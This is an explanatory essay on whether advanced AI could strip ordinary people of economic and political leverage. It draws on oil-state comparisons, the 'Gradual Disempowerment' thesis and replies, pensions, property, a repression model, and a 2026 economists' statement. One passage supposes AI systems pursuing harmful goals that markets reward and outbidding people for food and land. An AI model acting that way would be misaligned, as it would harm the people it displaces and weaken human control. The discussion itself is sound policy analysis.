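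One proposed warning sign is a government that gets its revenue the way oil states do, but the source of the money matters less than the institutions that control it. About 30 percent of Norway's state revenue comes from oil, and about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's comes from mining. Norway is one of the world's richest countries, while 73.5 percent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. However, Congo's long wars also explain much of its poverty.

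Kuwait is an intermediate case. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) described it as unruly but a possible model for politics in a rentier state, because its voters elect a parliament. Carnegie also argued that oil money holds back democracy in the Middle East because it frees governments from depending on their citizens. In the election before the article appeared, voters elected no women, although women were 55 percent of the electorate.

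AI could make a government even less dependent on its people than oil has. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them.

### Could everyone lose influence, including the owners?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, starting from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary to them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending and workers receive about 60 percent of income.

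If AI does the work, people lose influence both as consumers, because they have less to spend, and as citizens, because states need less from them. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways states depend on their citizens that AI could weaken: citizens pay taxes, staff the army and police, and write, interpret and enforce the laws. For example, a government with automated security forces does not have to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

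They then argue that AI would pursue harmful goals that markets and states already reward, and do so more effectively than people. Losses in one system would spread to others. For example, a company that replaces its workers becomes richer and can spend the money lobbying against limits on automation. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worst, they cannot afford food or land because AI systems outbid them, as the solar company outbid the tenant farmer.

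*Gradual Disempowerment* is most convincing about workers and least convincing about owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply, points out that income from AI goes to the people who own the capital, and competition does not force them to give property to their AI systems. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give people the money. The notes conclude that a small group is much more likely to gain extreme power than humans as a whole are to lose power, unless the AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones.

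That reply answers the claim that all of humanity loses control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares. Even on that account, states could lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a different assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. People who see their position getting worse might use their remaining votes to slow AI progress. The notes similarly argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But the response has to come while people still have the power to enforce it.

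### Votes, pensions and property

Pensioners have political power even though they produce little for the market. Governments in rich democracies protect their pensions, partly because older people vote in large numbers. If AI put most adults out of work, a universal income would benefit most voters, and a party that opposed it would struggle to win.

Pensioners' political power shows that votes count in a functioning democracy, but not that democracy would last if the state no longer needed workers. Today's pensioners paid contributions for decades, and workers support pensions because they expect to retire and don't want to support their parents alone. The state can also afford to pay pensions because younger people are working.

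Property rights do not depend on labor. Courts protect the property of an heir who has never worked as readily as anyone else's. But most people own little, so these rights would help them only if they first received a share of the machines. Broad ownership is therefore a stronger safeguard than a yearly payment.

Some people hope companies will support a universal income because they need customers. Stiefenhofer warns that if wages collapse, companies will produce more goods while fewer people can afford them. Drago and Laine answer that owners can buy from one another, and that the economy could turn to building data centers, securing territory or colonizing Mars. A single company also has little to gain from paying a tax to fund it, because recipients would spend most of the money at other companies.

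Owners might also share out of fear of revolt, as some oil rulers did. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that acts for the owners of capital. Automation lowers labor's share of income, which makes workers more likely to revolt, and the owners would lose everything in a successful revolt. The state can limit automation, pay for public benefits or repress the workers.

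In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output, while the cost of sharing enough to keep workers content rises with automation. Suppose repression costs 10 percent of output. If sharing costs 4 percent at first, the state shares, but once automation has raised that cost to 15 percent, repression is cheaper and the state switches to it. If the threat of revolt is very weak, a little sharing is enough and the state never switches. In a version that begins with a democracy, automation eventually leads the owners to support a coup.

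This result is in tension with Eibl and Hertog's finding that rulers of oil states became more generous when they faced a serious threat. One possible reason is that a country with a lot of oil and few people can buy loyalty cheaply. Governments have also responded differently to similar unrest. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico's government repressed miners who feared displacement, whereas American authorities looked for ways to compensate miners during the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. The model does not estimate the probability of repression, and it assumes that the state serves only the owners. But it shows that fear of unrest is not a reliable reason to expect a universal income.

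### "We Must Act Now"

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement on AI and the economy. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Korinek, who also worked on the tax proposals and the wage models, was on leave at Anthropic at the time.

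The signers warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They say this could raise living standards but also cause large-scale job losses. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it toward complementing people.

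Nearly 2,000 people signed the warning within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They included Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Jason Furman, who advised President Obama. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. So did Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who had long played down the threat to jobs, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. Acemoglu still doubts that AI will move as fast as its promoters expect.

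John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and wrote that he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that pursuing AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so steering has to come first.

The statement contains no proposal for a tax, universal income or public ownership, which helps explain how people with such different politics could sign it. The only clear preference in it is for AI that complements workers. If that approach succeeded, people would keep their wages and the leverage that comes with being needed, and governments would have less lost income to replace.
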